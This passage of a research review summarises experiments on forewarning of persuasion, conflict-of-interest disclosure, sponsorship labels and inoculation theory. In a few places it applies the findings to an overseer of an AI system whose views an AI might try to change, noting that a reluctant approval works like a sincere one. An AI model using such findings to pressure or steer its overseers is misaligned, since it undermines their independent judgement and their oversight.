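Wood and Quinn favoured biased thinking as the explanation but did not reject reactance. They noted that few experimenters had checked what motives their warnings aroused, so reviewers had to infer them from changes in opinion. It was often unclear whether a warning had threatened anyone's sense of freedom. They named Fukada's 1986 experiment as an exception and wrote that definitive evidence "awaits further primary research".

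A particular problem is that the warnings in these experiments were mild. The threat was typically a sentence or two from a stranger about subway fares or exams, and participants could ignore the speaker's advice without consequence. Knowles and Linn report newer work by Fuegen and Brehm indicating that weak threats may not arouse reactance and that very strong ones may overwhelm it. If so, these experiments could have missed a reaction that people would show to someone who had real power over them or who kept trying after they had refused.

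Biased thinking is therefore the better-supported explanation of resistance after a warning of topic and position. After a warning of intent alone, reactance may still explain much of the resistance, either directly or by prompting people to counterargue. Researchers could test this by warning people only of the speaker's intent, measuring how threatened they feel before the message begins, and distracting half of them while they listen. If the distracted people felt threatened and still resisted, counterarguing could not be the whole explanation.

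## When does an announced aim make people agree?

In many experiments, people who were warned that a speaker intended to persuade them usually moved towards the speaker's position before hearing any argument. This suggests that an announced intent to persuade does not always feel like a threat to people's freedom. Announcing an aim can also help a speaker whom people like, and it can make listeners uncomfortable about saying no. Some of this agreement is not a real change of mind.

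### Agreeing before hearing an argument

The first of the two syntheses by Wood and Quinn covers 20 experiments that measured opinions before the message. Warned people were closer to the speaker's position than unwarned people by d = 0.37, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.46. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average warned person would be closer to the speaker's position than about 64% of the unwarned group. Seventeen of the 20 effects were in this direction, and the interval around the random-effects estimate (0.43) also excludes zero. This agreement before the message is about as large and well established as the resistance that appears after it.

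The shift depended heavily on who was going to speak and on how persuasive the message was supposed to be.

| Condition | Average shift towards the speaker | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker was an expert | 0.71 | 12 |
| The speaker was a peer | −0.04 | 3 |
| Earlier audiences had found the message persuasive | 0.88 | 7 |
| Only the experimenter called the message persuasive | 0.34 | 3 |
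| The warning gave the intent, topic and position | 0.42 | 8 |
| The warning gave the topic and position | 0.22 | 8 |
| The warning gave the topic alone | 0.11 | 3 |
| The experimenter then cancelled the message | 0.08 | 7 |

It is hard to tell how much of the 0.71 is due to expertise itself, because experts tended to appear in experiments that also described the message as highly persuasive, dealt with a factual question, and delivered the warning live or on tape. Peers tended to appear in experiments with written warnings about matters of opinion.

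The figure for peers is also less reliable than it looks. Of the three experiments behind it, Petty's (1977) was the only one in the main set whose topic clearly affected participants' immediate interests, which usually makes people resist. Another, by Cialdini and colleagues (1976), combined people who cared about the topic with people who did not. Among those who did not, the shift was 0.29, and an earlier experiment by Cialdini's group found 0.19. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, but people may still shift slightly towards peers on unimportant topics.

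Warnings that mentioned an intent to persuade were followed by more agreement (an average of 0.42) than warnings that gave only the topic and position (0.22). However, all three peer experiments were in the topic-and-position group. Without them, that group's average rises to about 0.33, so mentioning the intent may have added little.

### Saving face or looking reasonable

In 1965, McGuire and Millman proposed that people agree in advance to protect their self-esteem. On their account, a warning that a powerful message is coming makes people worry that they will turn out to be gullible. If they move partway toward its position before hearing it, the message will seem to have changed them less.

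Cialdini and colleagues thought people were moving towards the middle of the scale rather than towards the speaker. A moderate position is easy to defend and looks open-minded, which helps someone about to discuss the issue with an opponent. In their 1973 and 1976 experiments, opinions returned to where they had started when the experimenters cancelled the discussion.

These accounts are hard to tell apart because the speakers nearly always opposed participants' existing views, so anyone who moved towards the middle of the scale also moved towards the speaker.

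Wood and Quinn favour McGuire and Millman's explanation, partly because people moved very little when they knew only the topic. People can move to the middle to look moderate without knowing the speaker's position, but they need to know it before they can agree with it. The larger shifts for experts and for messages with a good record also fit this explanation, since people would most expect to give in to those messages. People who expected to state their views in public, where a reputation for open-mindedness matters most, moved by −0.14, compared with 0.40 for those who expected to answer privately on a questionnaire.

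The topic-only average comes from only three experiments, and its interval (−0.25 to 0.46) includes the overall average of 0.37, so we can't rule out a typical shift. The public average comes from only two experiments. Two other experiments provide a better test because they varied privacy within the same study, and their results were in the opposite direction. People who expected to discuss the topic with someone who disagreed moved by 0.87, while those who expected to give their views privately moved by 0.29. That difference could be due to chance (p = .08), but it is consistent with what Cialdini's account predicts.

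The early shift toward agreement was also larger on factual questions (0.78) than on matters of opinion (0.30), which contradicts McGuire and Millman. They expected little early agreement on factual questions, because a person who changes their mind about a fact can say they are responding to the evidence. But the type of question may not explain the difference, since the factual experiments also tended to use experts and messages described as persuasive.

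Warning people about a speaker who is on their side but holds more extreme views could in principle distinguish agreement from moderation, because agreement would make them more extreme and moderation would move them towards the middle. The average effect in the four available experiments was −0.10, with an interval from −0.45 to 0.26, which supports neither explanation.

The fear of looking gullible probably explains more of these results than the wish to look moderate, but the wish to look moderate may matter more when people expect a face-to-face discussion. Like the reactance explanation, this is an inference from patterns of opinion change.

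### Was it just deference to experts?

A plainer explanation is that an expert's disagreement is some evidence that you are wrong. It would then be sensible to shift your view a little before hearing the details, and you wouldn't be protecting anything by doing so.

If so, it shouldn't matter whether people expect to hear the message themselves. Cooper and Jones (1970) and Hass and Mann (1976) each told some participants about a message that other people would receive, and neither study found a significant change in those participants' opinions. In Hass and Mann's study, the speaker was an expert and the message was supposedly very persuasive. Wood and Quinn could not calculate effect sizes for these groups, which were so small that a modest shift could easily have gone undetected.

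Cancelled messages provide a further test, because cancelling a talk doesn't change the speaker's expertise. Six experiments compared the opinions of people who still expected a message with those of people who had just learned it was cancelled. The effect was smaller after cancellation in all six, and the simple average fell from 0.43 to 0.09. Most of the agreement seems to have depended on people expecting to have to listen.

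Hass and Mann's two experiments are a partial exception. The shift fell by about half in both, from 1.01 to 0.49 in one and from 1.16 to 0.57 in the other. Neither remaining shift is distinguishable from zero, but both are large enough to suggest that some people took the expert's disagreement as a reason to reconsider.

Early agreement does not seem to give the speaker a lasting advantage. McGuire and Millman used general social and political topics, such as how hard it will be to find a cure for cancer. Before the message, warned participants were 0.24 closer to the speaker's position, a shift not quite distinguishable from zero. After the message, warned and unwarned people had the same average opinion. Across the wider collection, neither an expert speaker nor a reputedly persuasive message reliably changed how warned people responded after hearing the arguments.

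The timing of a decision therefore matters. If a committee votes after an expert's announcement but before the presentation, it may look more favourable to the expert's position than it was the day before or will be after the presentation.

### When the topic matters to people

Three experiments varied involvement and measured opinions before the message. Two varied the start date of a new university policy, such as a tuition increase. The third asked female high school students about several topics, including waiting a year after school before marrying, and grouped the students by how important they said the issue was.

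On involving topics, warned people moved away from the speaker (−0.31, interval −0.61 to −0.02). On less involving topics, they moved slightly towards the speaker (0.07), which could be chance. The reversal appeared in all three experiments, but two of them had participants write down their thoughts before giving an opinion, which by itself tends to reduce early agreement. In the four experiments that used this step, the average shift was −0.02.

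Early agreement seems to need little thought. In two experiments, participants worked on an unrelated task between the warning and the questionnaire, and still moved an average of 0.60 towards the speaker's position. In Petty's experiment, the topic mattered to the students. Those with time to think moved 0.27 away from the speaker's position, while those with a task to do moved 0.34 towards it. Neither shift is distinguishable from zero on its own, but together they fit the idea that people agree by default and resist when they have the motive and the time to think of objections.

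Thinking doesn't always produce resistance. In a 1975 experiment by Mays, an expert was about to deliver a message described as highly persuasive. Participants who listed their thoughts moved towards the speaker's position by 1.17, compared with 0.61 for those who simply waited. With 16 people in each group, this difference is weak evidence that listing thoughts increased agreement, but listing them did not stop participants from moving towards the speaker's position.

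All the experiments on topics that mattered to participants used warnings about a peer's message, and the experiments with expert speakers used topics with little at stake. None of them tested how people respond when an expert announces an intention to change their minds about something that affects them. An overseer of an AI system with a good record would be in roughly that position, and the two sets of results suggest opposite predictions about how the overseer would respond.

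### Speakers people like

In *Opinion change as a function of the communicator's attractiveness and desire to influence* (1965), Judson Mills and Elliot Aronson found that an attractive woman changed an audience's opinions more when she openly said she wanted to influence them, even though her looks had nothing to do with the topic. But Wood and Quinn note that the statement came after the message, so the study may not show what happens when a likeable speaker announces the aim first.

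Marc-André Reinhard, Matthias Messner and Siegfried Sporer studied this idea in consumer research. Their paper *Explicit persuasive intent and its impact on success at persuasion* (2006) reported that openness about wanting to persuade helped attractive or likeable communicators. Their *Compliance through direct persuasive appeals* (2008) looked at behaviour as well as opinions. According to a summary of the study quoted in a blog post, *Should attractive people use different techniques to be persuasive than unattractive people?* (2010), people were more likely to follow an attractive woman's recommendation when she was frank about wanting to change their behaviour.

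Their explanation is that people who notice a persuasion attempt usually wonder what the persuader stands to gain, and the attempt is less effective if the motive seems selfish. Listeners interpret an appealing speaker's motives more charitably. Once they stop suspecting selfishness, a frank statement of intent no longer counts against the speaker and may even seem candid.

This is plausible, but most of the modern evidence comes from one group. Reinhard and Messner also wrote *The effects of source likeability and need for cognition on advertising effectiveness* (2009), and both contributed to *‘I Want to Persuade You!’* (2017), which tested whether a communicator's social engagement has a similar benefit. These studies deal with advertising and consumer recommendations, where a wrong decision has minor consequences. They show that a stated intent to persuade need not hurt a speaker, but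 not how much charm would help someone who wanted to change an audience's moral views.

### Advisers who disclose what they stand to gain

Regulators often require financial advisers to tell clients about conflicts of interest, such as earning a commission on one fund. Such a disclosure goes further than announcing an intent to persuade, because it also gives the client a reason to suspect the advice. It should therefore be more likely to protect the client.

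Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. Their experiment, which Cain also described in a doctoral dissertation, involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who worked as either advisers or estimators. The estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the closer their estimates were to its value. The advisers had examined the jar closely and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator without revealing who had written it.

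Some advisers earned more when the estimate of a jar's value was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and half of these conflicts of interest were disclosed to the estimators in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
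| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Adviser's exaggeration compared with own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average estimate by the listener | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Listener's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate more than twice as much. Cain suggests that they may have expected listeners to discount the advice and raised their figures to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, an effect called moral licensing.

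The listeners made some allowance for the bias. Suggestions rose by $4.00 with disclosure, while estimates rose by only $1.33, so listeners discounted about two thirds of the extra exaggeration. Neither the increase in discounting (p = .11) nor the rise in estimates (p = .19) was statistically significant. But the listeners' errors grew significantly, and they earned less.

The experiment has a flaw, which Cain acknowledges. People tended to underestimate the jars' contents, so inflated advice sometimes moved their estimates closer to the truth, and a listener who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, even though individual estimates were further off than without disclosure.

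A second experiment, with 261 participants, avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses near the campus. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds. This time estimators discounted disclosed advice significantly, which tended to improve their estimates. But advisers again inflated their figures more after a disclosure, and estimators did not discount enough to make up for it. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2020) later added competition and reputation to the coin-jar task and reported further perverse effects of disclosure.

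Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research finding that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments from drug companies to prescribers, and larger payments went to fewer doctors. These laws make payments public, so they may restrain doctors in ways that telling a patient privately would not.

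One reason listeners discount too little is anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just considered. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, and offered prizes for accuracy. They first suggested an answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person trying to get them to answer too high, and others read that the person wanted them to answer too low. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, but the disclosures had no significant effect. The disclosures told students which way the person wanted to mislead them, but not what the right number was.

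### Trusting advice less and following it more

In the coin-jar experiment, the adviser and the listener never met. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) brought them face to face and found that listeners trusted the advice less after a disclosure but were more likely to follow it.

The first of their six experiments paired strangers in and around a truck parked in Pittsburgh. One person in each pair, the adviser, advised the other, the chooser, who chose between two dice lotteries. Lottery A had clearly better prizes than lottery B, and 98% of people in a pilot study preferred it. The chooser saw the full list of prizes, so needed little advice. In the conflicted pairs, the adviser got a roll of the die only if the chooser picked B. Some of these advisers had to write that choosing B was in their interest and that they would get nothing if the chooser picked A.

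The share of choosers who picked the worse lottery rose from 42% without a disclosure to 76% with one. Among choosers whose advisers had recommended B, those who received a disclosure were less likely to think that the adviser had put their interests first (2.86 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.35) and felt more uncomfortable about turning the advice down (3.14, compared with 2.57). Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. Once both people know what the adviser wants, the disclosure works like a request for a favour, which is hard to refuse in person.

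The later experiments changed the size of the prizes, the source of the disclosure and the privacy of the choice.

| What the experiment compared | Share choosing the worse lottery |
|---|---|
| Larger prizes: no disclosure / adviser disclosed | 30% / 75% |
| Third party disclosed / adviser disclosed | 53% / 75% |
| Third party disclosed, adviser unaware / third party disclosed, adviser aware / adviser disclosed | 43% / 60% / 77% |
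| Choice made in private: no disclosure / adviser disclosed | 12% / 42% |
| Adviser disclosed: choice in front of adviser / final choice after adviser left | 71% / 41% |
| Prize known only to the adviser: no disclosure / adviser disclosed | 55% / 82% |

Trust was about equally low whether the adviser or a third party disclosed the conflict, so the loss of trust seems to come from the information itself. The pressure depended much more on who disclosed the conflict and who was watching. It was weakest when choosers learned of the conflict from a note and believed the adviser was unaware that they knew. The note also told them not to mention the conflict, which could have hinted that they should be careful, but they trusted the adviser no less than choosers did after a personal disclosure.

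The choosers may have picked B simply out of kindness, since it is reasonable to give up a slightly better chance of a gift card so that a stranger can win something too. Sah and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because choosers in the first experiment were less pleased with their choice after a disclosure. But none of the three later experiments that compared disclosure with no disclosure found such a difference. A better argument against it is that fewer people picked B when a third party disclosed the conflict, or when the chooser decided alone, even though the adviser stood to gain just as much.

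Kindness can't be ruled out completely as a motive. Even among people who chose in private, disclosure raised the share picking the worse lottery from 12% to 42%. Sah and colleagues describe this as a lingering burden, and the choosers knew that the adviser would eventually learn the outcome. But some may have wanted the adviser to get the reward.

Most of this was compliance in Kelman's sense rather than persuasion, because the choosers' opinions hardly changed. On average they still rated A as the more attractive lottery, and many who had picked B in front of the adviser switched after the adviser left. This is still a problem for anyone who needs a sincere judgement from an overseer, because a reluctant approval has the same practical effect as a willing one.

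This pressure can also arise when the conflict of interest is not financial. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), by the same three researchers, reports three experiments with medical scenarios and one field experiment with real financial consequences. The experiments included non-financial conflicts of interest. Disclosure again reduced trust in the advice, but it also made people worry that refusing would look like an accusation. If a patient turns down a treatment after the doctor discloses an interest in it, the refusal can suggest that the patient thinks the doctor is biased, even if the patient just dislikes the risk.

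A disclosure can also raise trust, at least in the speaker's competence. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and become easier to persuade. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

Sah and colleagues recommend that someone other than the adviser disclose the conflict of interest, that people decide away from the adviser, and that they have an easy, impersonal way to refuse. These measures reduce the pressure to comply, but they do nothing about anchoring or about advisers who exaggerate more once their interests are known. Sah and colleagues would prefer to remove the conflict where possible, or to give people access to advice from someone who doesn't have one.

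## What do people conclude about a persuader whose aim they recognise?

In the experiments on conflicts of interest, people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, even when they followed the advice. The forewarning experiments mostly measured opinions about a topic, such as exams or X-rays, so they provide little evidence on how a warning affects opinions of the speaker. Consumer researchers have studied people's opinions of persuaders for about thirty years, usually with advertisements and salespeople. Their results matter to any persuader who will speak to the same people again, because listeners who stop trusting a speaker will probably still distrust that speaker in the next conversation.

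### The persuasion knowledge model

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that earlier theories had left out what ordinary people know about persuasion. In their model, listeners have their own goals and three kinds of knowledge. For a woman buying a used car, topic knowledge is what she knows about cars and prices. Agent knowledge is what she believes about this particular seller, perhaps that he sold her neighbour a reliable car. Persuasion knowledge is what she believes about sellers and their tactics in general.

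Suppose the seller mentions that another customer is coming to see the car at four o'clock. A buyer who takes the remark at face value concludes that the car is in demand, while one who recognises it as a way of hurrying buyers learns little about the car and something about the seller. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives an example of missing information, a restaurant's page on the review site Yelp that lacks its sanitary inspection grade. Most readers would attribute this to an oversight or a glitch, but a reader who knows why a business might leave out a bad grade may see the omission as deliberate.

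The buyer then has to decide how to respond, which is called coping in the model. She might walk out, ask for the other customer's name, or haggle. She might also buy the car, because she can tell from her topic knowledge that the price is good whatever the seller is trying to do. *This is Advertising!*, a study of brand placement on television, describes people as using persuasion knowledge to decide whether they want to be persuaded or to resist. The model predicts that the buyer will revise her opinions of both the car and the seller, but the direction depends on what she thinks of the tactic, so distrust is not automatic.

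This flexibility makes the model hard to refute, since buying the car and walking out both count as coping. Most of its testable claims come from later work on when people notice a motive and which tactics they object to. Listeners who hear an announcement of intent learn the speaker's motive, but they still have to work out which tactics the speaker is using and whether those tactics are fair.

### When people notice a motive

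People often miss a motive that they would recognise if they stopped to think. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) proposed that whether people notice a motive depends on how easily it comes to mind and how much attention they can spare. Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* describes how they tested this with a salesperson who flattered a customer. Flattery before a purchase looks like an attempt to make a sale, while flattery afterwards has a less obvious purpose. Some participants were in the customer's position and had to attend to the conversation, while others only observed.

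When the flattery came before the purchase, customers and observers both thought the salesperson less sincere. When it came afterwards, the busy customers rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did. Campbell and Kirmani argue that people form a first impression automatically ("she seems nice") and correct it for ulterior motives only if they have attention left over. Busy customers did become suspicious if something unrelated to the sale had already reminded them of persuasive motives. According to Xing's notes, reminders about motives had this effect but reminders about tactics in general did not.

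These results favour stating the intent openly, because a stated motive comes to mind easily even for a busy listener. Preparing objections probably takes much more effort, which would explain why a filler task removed people's resistance after a warning of topic and position in the distraction experiments described earlier. If so, a busy listener may trust the speaker less and still have no answer to the argument.

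Greater suspicion does not necessarily make people more accurate, because they can also overreact to a persuader's motive. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main found that shoppers flattered before buying adjusted accurately for the ulterior motive, while those flattered afterwards reacted more negatively than the situation justified. UBC News describes related experiments by Main, Peter Darke and Darren Dahl, in which 102 students bought sunglasses at a kiosk in a student union building and the clerks complimented them before or after the sale. Main's finding is compatible with Campbell and Kirmani's, since a customer can be less suspicious than an observer and still more suspicious than the facts warrant.

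Flattery can still influence people who recognise the motive behind it. In another study, participants read a leaflet from a new department store that praised their sense of style. Scientific American reports that they overwhelmingly recognised it as flattery intended to sell clothes. According to HKUST (2010), the university's summary of the research, 80% of those who chose a coupon after a delay picked the flattering store's, compared with 54% of those who chose immediately. This pattern resembles the sleeper effect.

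In a further experiment, participants learned of the store's drawbacks, such as high prices. This lowered their stated opinions of the store but did not weaken the favourable automatic reaction that the flattery had created. Writing about one of their own good qualities before reading the leaflet protected people better, presumably because they then needed the compliment less. This remedy is specific to flattery, so there is no reason to expect it to help against a moral argument.

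### What sponsorship labels do

Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi combined the research that followed from the model in *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021). They report that in most studies, persuasion knowledge made people cope more actively and evaluate marketers' actions less favourably, but that the findings varied considerably. Rimtailing's *Cruise Through When People Suspect Selling* (2022), a retail consultant's blog post about the paper, puts the number of data sets at 171 and lists conditions that made the negative effect larger, including pitches that seemed personalised, unfamiliar products, and products that buyers could judge only by using them.

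Studies of sponsorship disclosure test more directly what happens when someone reveals a persuasive aim. Sponsored content is advertising inside something that looks like ordinary media, such as a product placed in a film or a blogger's review that a company paid for. Regulators want audiences to know about the payment, so programmes carry notices about product placement and social media posts carry tags such as "#spon". *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers that compared people who saw such a notice with people who did not. The papers were based on 57 distinct data sets and 278,791 respondents.

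They report correlations. The right-hand column shows these converted to standardised effects, assuming groups of equal size. A plus sign here means more of the outcome named in the first column.

| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | .255 | +0.53 |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | .257 | +0.53 |
| Resistance (scepticism, feeling deceived, critical reading) | .110 | +0.22 |
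| Credibility of the source or message | −.132 | −0.27 |
| Attitude to the brand | −.108 | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or act | −.023 | −0.05 |

All of these except the last are statistically distinguishable from zero. In this synthesis, "resistance" means negative reactions to the content, whereas in the forewarning research it means a smaller change of opinion. The nearest equivalent to the forewarning result is the effect on brand attitude, which at −0.22 is a little over half of Wood and Quinn's −0.38. The comparison is loose because few people have a settled view of a product such as shampoo that they would want to defend.

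The labels clearly informed people, but they had much less effect on what people thought of the brand and hardly changed what people said they would buy. A lack of data probably doesn't explain the result for buying intentions, which is based on 66 estimates and by far the largest sample of any outcome.

Eisend and colleagues also examined why labels lower opinions, using a path model that separated recognising content as advertising from understanding that it aims to persuade. Recognition was associated with better memory for the brand but had almost no overall relationship with people's attitude to it (−.02). Understanding the persuasive intent had little relationship with memory and a clear negative one with attitude (−.33). People seem to mind the attempt to influence them more than knowing that they are looking at an advertisement.

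The model is built from correlations, so it cannot establish what causes what. For example, someone who already dislikes a brand may be quicker to see a selling motive. Several of the correlations also come from only three or four estimates. Still, the result suggests that telling people what something is and telling them what it is meant to do can have quite different effects, and that the second does the persuader more harm.

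### What made labels stronger or weaker

The synthesis compared labels by timing, wording, audience and product. The first figure in each cell below is the correlation for the first condition named in that row.

| Comparison | Attitude to the brand | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Label after the content / before or during it | −.35 / −.05 | −.42 / −.01 |
| Label states the persuasive intent / does not | −.17 / −.09 | −.09 / −.14 |
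| Label uses the word "advertising" / does not | −.06 / −.12 | +.01 / −.15 |
| Product is high-involvement / low-involvement | −.07 / −.15 | −.04 / −.30 |

Both timing differences are statistically significant, as are the credibility differences for the word "advertising" and for involvement. Eisend and colleagues made roughly 100 such comparisons across six outcomes, and about 15 were significant, where chance alone would produce about five. The timing results are strong enough to take seriously, but the result for the word "advertising" is based on only six estimates and could easily be due to chance.

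A label that came after the content reduced the source's credibility far more than one that came earlier. Understanding of the persuasive intent rose about equally whether the label came last (.28) or not (.25), although Eisend and colleagues had expected late labels to lower evaluations by bringing more persuasion knowledge to mind. People may instead think less of the source because they feel deceived when they learn that a review they took as sincere was an advertisement. This effect may not last, since late discounting cues quickly lost their effect in research on the sleeper effect, but the synthesis did not compare immediate and delayed measurements.

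Labels that stated the persuasive intent increased people's understanding of it much more than other labels did (.45 compared with .20), with no statistically significant difference in brand attitude or credibility. Stating the intent may still lower brand attitude further. If understanding lowers brand attitude as much as the path model suggests, the additional understanding should lower it by a further .08, almost exactly the difference in the table. The synthesis had only 11 estimates for labels that stated the intent, too few to reliably detect an effect of that size.

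In the forewarning experiments, a warning usually had more effect on people with more at stake. Disclosure, by contrast, damaged credibility less for high-involvement products, and the blog post on Eisend and Tarrahi's paper likewise reports that persuasion knowledge mattered less to shoppers who were highly involved in a purchase. One possible reason for the difference is that the forewarning messages attacked opinions people already held, so involvement gave them more reason to defend themselves. A shopper choosing an expensive camera usually has no such opinion to protect and wants to know whether the camera is good, so the source matters less, as the elaboration likelihood model would predict.

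The effect of a sponsorship label also depends on the audience, since it helps only people who already have beliefs about sponsorship to apply. Disclosure clearly increased recognition of advertising among adults (.30) but made almost no difference among children and adolescents (.02). American participants lost more trust in the source than others did (−.23, compared with −.03). Over the years, the damage to brand attitude shrank while people's understanding of the persuasive intent stayed about the same, perhaps because audiences became used to the labels and stopped holding them against the brand.

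### When recognising a tactic raises trust

Mathew Isaac and Kent Grayson thought researchers had concentrated on tactics people dislike. They asked more than 400 consumers about 20 common advertising and sales tactics. According to Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017), some participants scored each tactic on six positive and six negative traits, and others picked the one of twelve words that best described it. Promises to match a competitor's price or to refund a dissatisfied customer ranked as the most trustworthy. Offers for a "limited time" and comparisons between the product and something unrelated, such as a precious jewel, ranked near the bottom. According to Schonbrun's press report on the study, 13 of the 20 tactics drew favourable responses.

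Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, then tested whether thinking about a tactic can raise trust. In one experiment, before seeing an advertisement for headphones, one group thought about why a company might have chosen a particular advertising approach, and the other thought about what they look for in headphones. The first group liked the advertisement more than the second did when it quoted positive reviews from industry experts, but not when it used testimonials from paid actors.

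One would expect this result if people can recognise a persuasion attempt and approve of it. But praise from independent experts is also better evidence about headphones than praise from paid actors. The instruction may have led people to scrutinise the advertisement, in the sense used earlier, and so give more weight to good evidence. Either explanation is encouraging for a persuader who announces an aim and then argues well.

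In *Priming Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2020) also criticised how other researchers bring persuasion knowledge to mind. They pointed out that experimenters often use material that focuses on scepticism, for instance by reminding participants that marketers try to manipulate them. In three experiments with more than 2,500 people, they compared these one-sided prompts with balanced ones that covered both good and bad motives, and found that the two could produce different amounts of scepticism. So an experiment that finds scepticism after a one-sided prompt has not shown that recognising a motive is enough to cause it.

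It is uncertain how far this undermines the pooled results. The problem is bigger for Eisend and Tarrahi's synthesis, which covers research on persuasion knowledge in general, than for the synthesis on sponsorship, where participants mostly saw a short factual label. Sponsorship research has a different bias towards suspicion, because it studies advertising that people might otherwise have mistaken for something else. Audiences who learn that they are seeing advertising have some reason to feel tricked, and more reason than they would with a speaker who never hid the aim of persuading them.

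Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, credit the field with finding effects that apply to traditional media advertising, but want more theory to explain them. They suggest borrowing from dual-process theories, as Campbell and Kirmani's account of flattery already does. These theories distinguish quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Isaac and Calder also want researchers to look beyond traditional advertising to content marketing, in which companies publish articles or videos that people might seek out for their own sake. The field's evidence applies even less directly to moral and political argument.

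### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

Most of the small harm a sponsorship label does to a persuader seems to come from late disclosure, so the timing that best protects listeners also appears to harm an honest persuader least. The harm can also extend to whoever is behind the message. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed a chatbot's persuasive intent, participants' persuasion knowledge rose (d = 0.49) and they thought less of the campaign using it.

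The path model contains a faint hint that a persuader might recover some of this through a reputation for honesty. Given how much the labels increased persuasion knowledge, the expected correlation between disclosure and negative reactions to the content was about .18, but the actual correlation was .11. The labels may have softened the reaction, perhaps because people appreciated the openness. However, the model shows no such benefit for credibility, where the remaining effect of disclosure was slightly negative (−.07). Small discrepancies like these can also arise when a model combines correlations from different studies.

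In most sponsorship studies, the audience had no particular reason to think that the sponsor had chosen to be open. Labels are often a legal requirement, and sponsors get little credit for obeying the law. Research on default nudges comes closer to testing voluntary openness. A default nudge is a preselected option that people get unless they opt out, such as a ticked box that adds a carbon offset to a flight. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) found that people went along with online defaults more when whoever set the default volunteered the disclosure. *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices* concludes from earlier research that transparent nudges are often about as effective as hidden ones, and finds that shoppers accept the transparent ones more readily.

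Leaving a box ticked is much easier than changing one's mind, and inertia keeps a default effective even when people have noticed it. These studies show that volunteering an aim need not backfire, but not that it makes a speaker's arguments more convincing.

If candour does earn trust, insincere persuaders also have a reason to use it. A salesperson who opens with "I'll be honest, I'm on commission" may be frank, or may have learned that the line works. On Friestad and Wright's account, a listener who comes to recognise the line as a tactic will see it differently from then on, and any advantage will depend on whether people still think the tactic is fair. Eisend and colleagues leave to future research the question of when a disclosure counts as a credible tactic. Until researchers answer it, a persuader who announces an aim can expect to lose a little trust and can't count on regaining it.

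## Does exposure to weakened arguments protect people better than a bare warning?

An announcement of intent leaves listeners to find their own objections, and people who are busy or new to a subject may not find any. William McGuire's inoculation theory proposes showing people some of the opposing arguments in advance, together with replies. Researchers usually compare inoculation with no treatment. For an overseer, the more useful comparison is with a simple warning, which takes one sentence and doesn't require anyone to know what the speaker will argue.

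### Beliefs that nobody has had to defend

McGuire started from the idea that people protect their beliefs by avoiding arguments against them. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), he compared such people to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who has had no chance to build up immunity. They are very confident of their beliefs but very easily shaken when they have to listen to a strong attack.

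To test this, he needed beliefs that almost everyone held and hardly anyone had heard criticised. He called them cultural truisms and found his best examples in health advice, such as brushing your teeth after every meal or having a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, notes that most students in his samples marked the top of a 15-point scale for such statements. Some moral values may also be truisms in this sense, since few people ever have to argue for them.

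An inoculation begins with a threat, which is anything that makes people realise their belief is open to attack and so gives them a reason to defend it. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) explain that the threat can be an explicit forewarning or just the unexpected sight of an objection. The next step is to present a weak argument against the belief, with a rebuttal. McGuire wanted the argument to stimulate people's defences without overcoming them. One of his messages concerned the truism that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. It mentioned the objection that this would swamp medical facilities, then explained in detail why the objection was mistaken.

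The germ-free picture may be exaggerated. In a pilot study, Foster gave undergraduates five minutes to write arguments against various statements, and they produced about as many against truisms as against more controversial statements. Defending a truism may be harder than attacking one, judging by McGuire's results when he asked people to try.

### Supporting arguments and refuted objections

In 1961, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis compared two ways of defending people's belief in a truism. The supportive defence gave reasons for the belief, while the refutational defence presented objections and rebutted them. Two days later, participants read a strong attack on the truism. Vinson (1978), in a master's thesis also called *Resistance to Persuasion*, gives the average levels of belief on the 15-point scale.

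| What participants read | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.62 |
| The attack alone | 6.64 |
| Supporting arguments, then the attack | 7.39 |
| Refuted objections, then the attack | about 10.3 |

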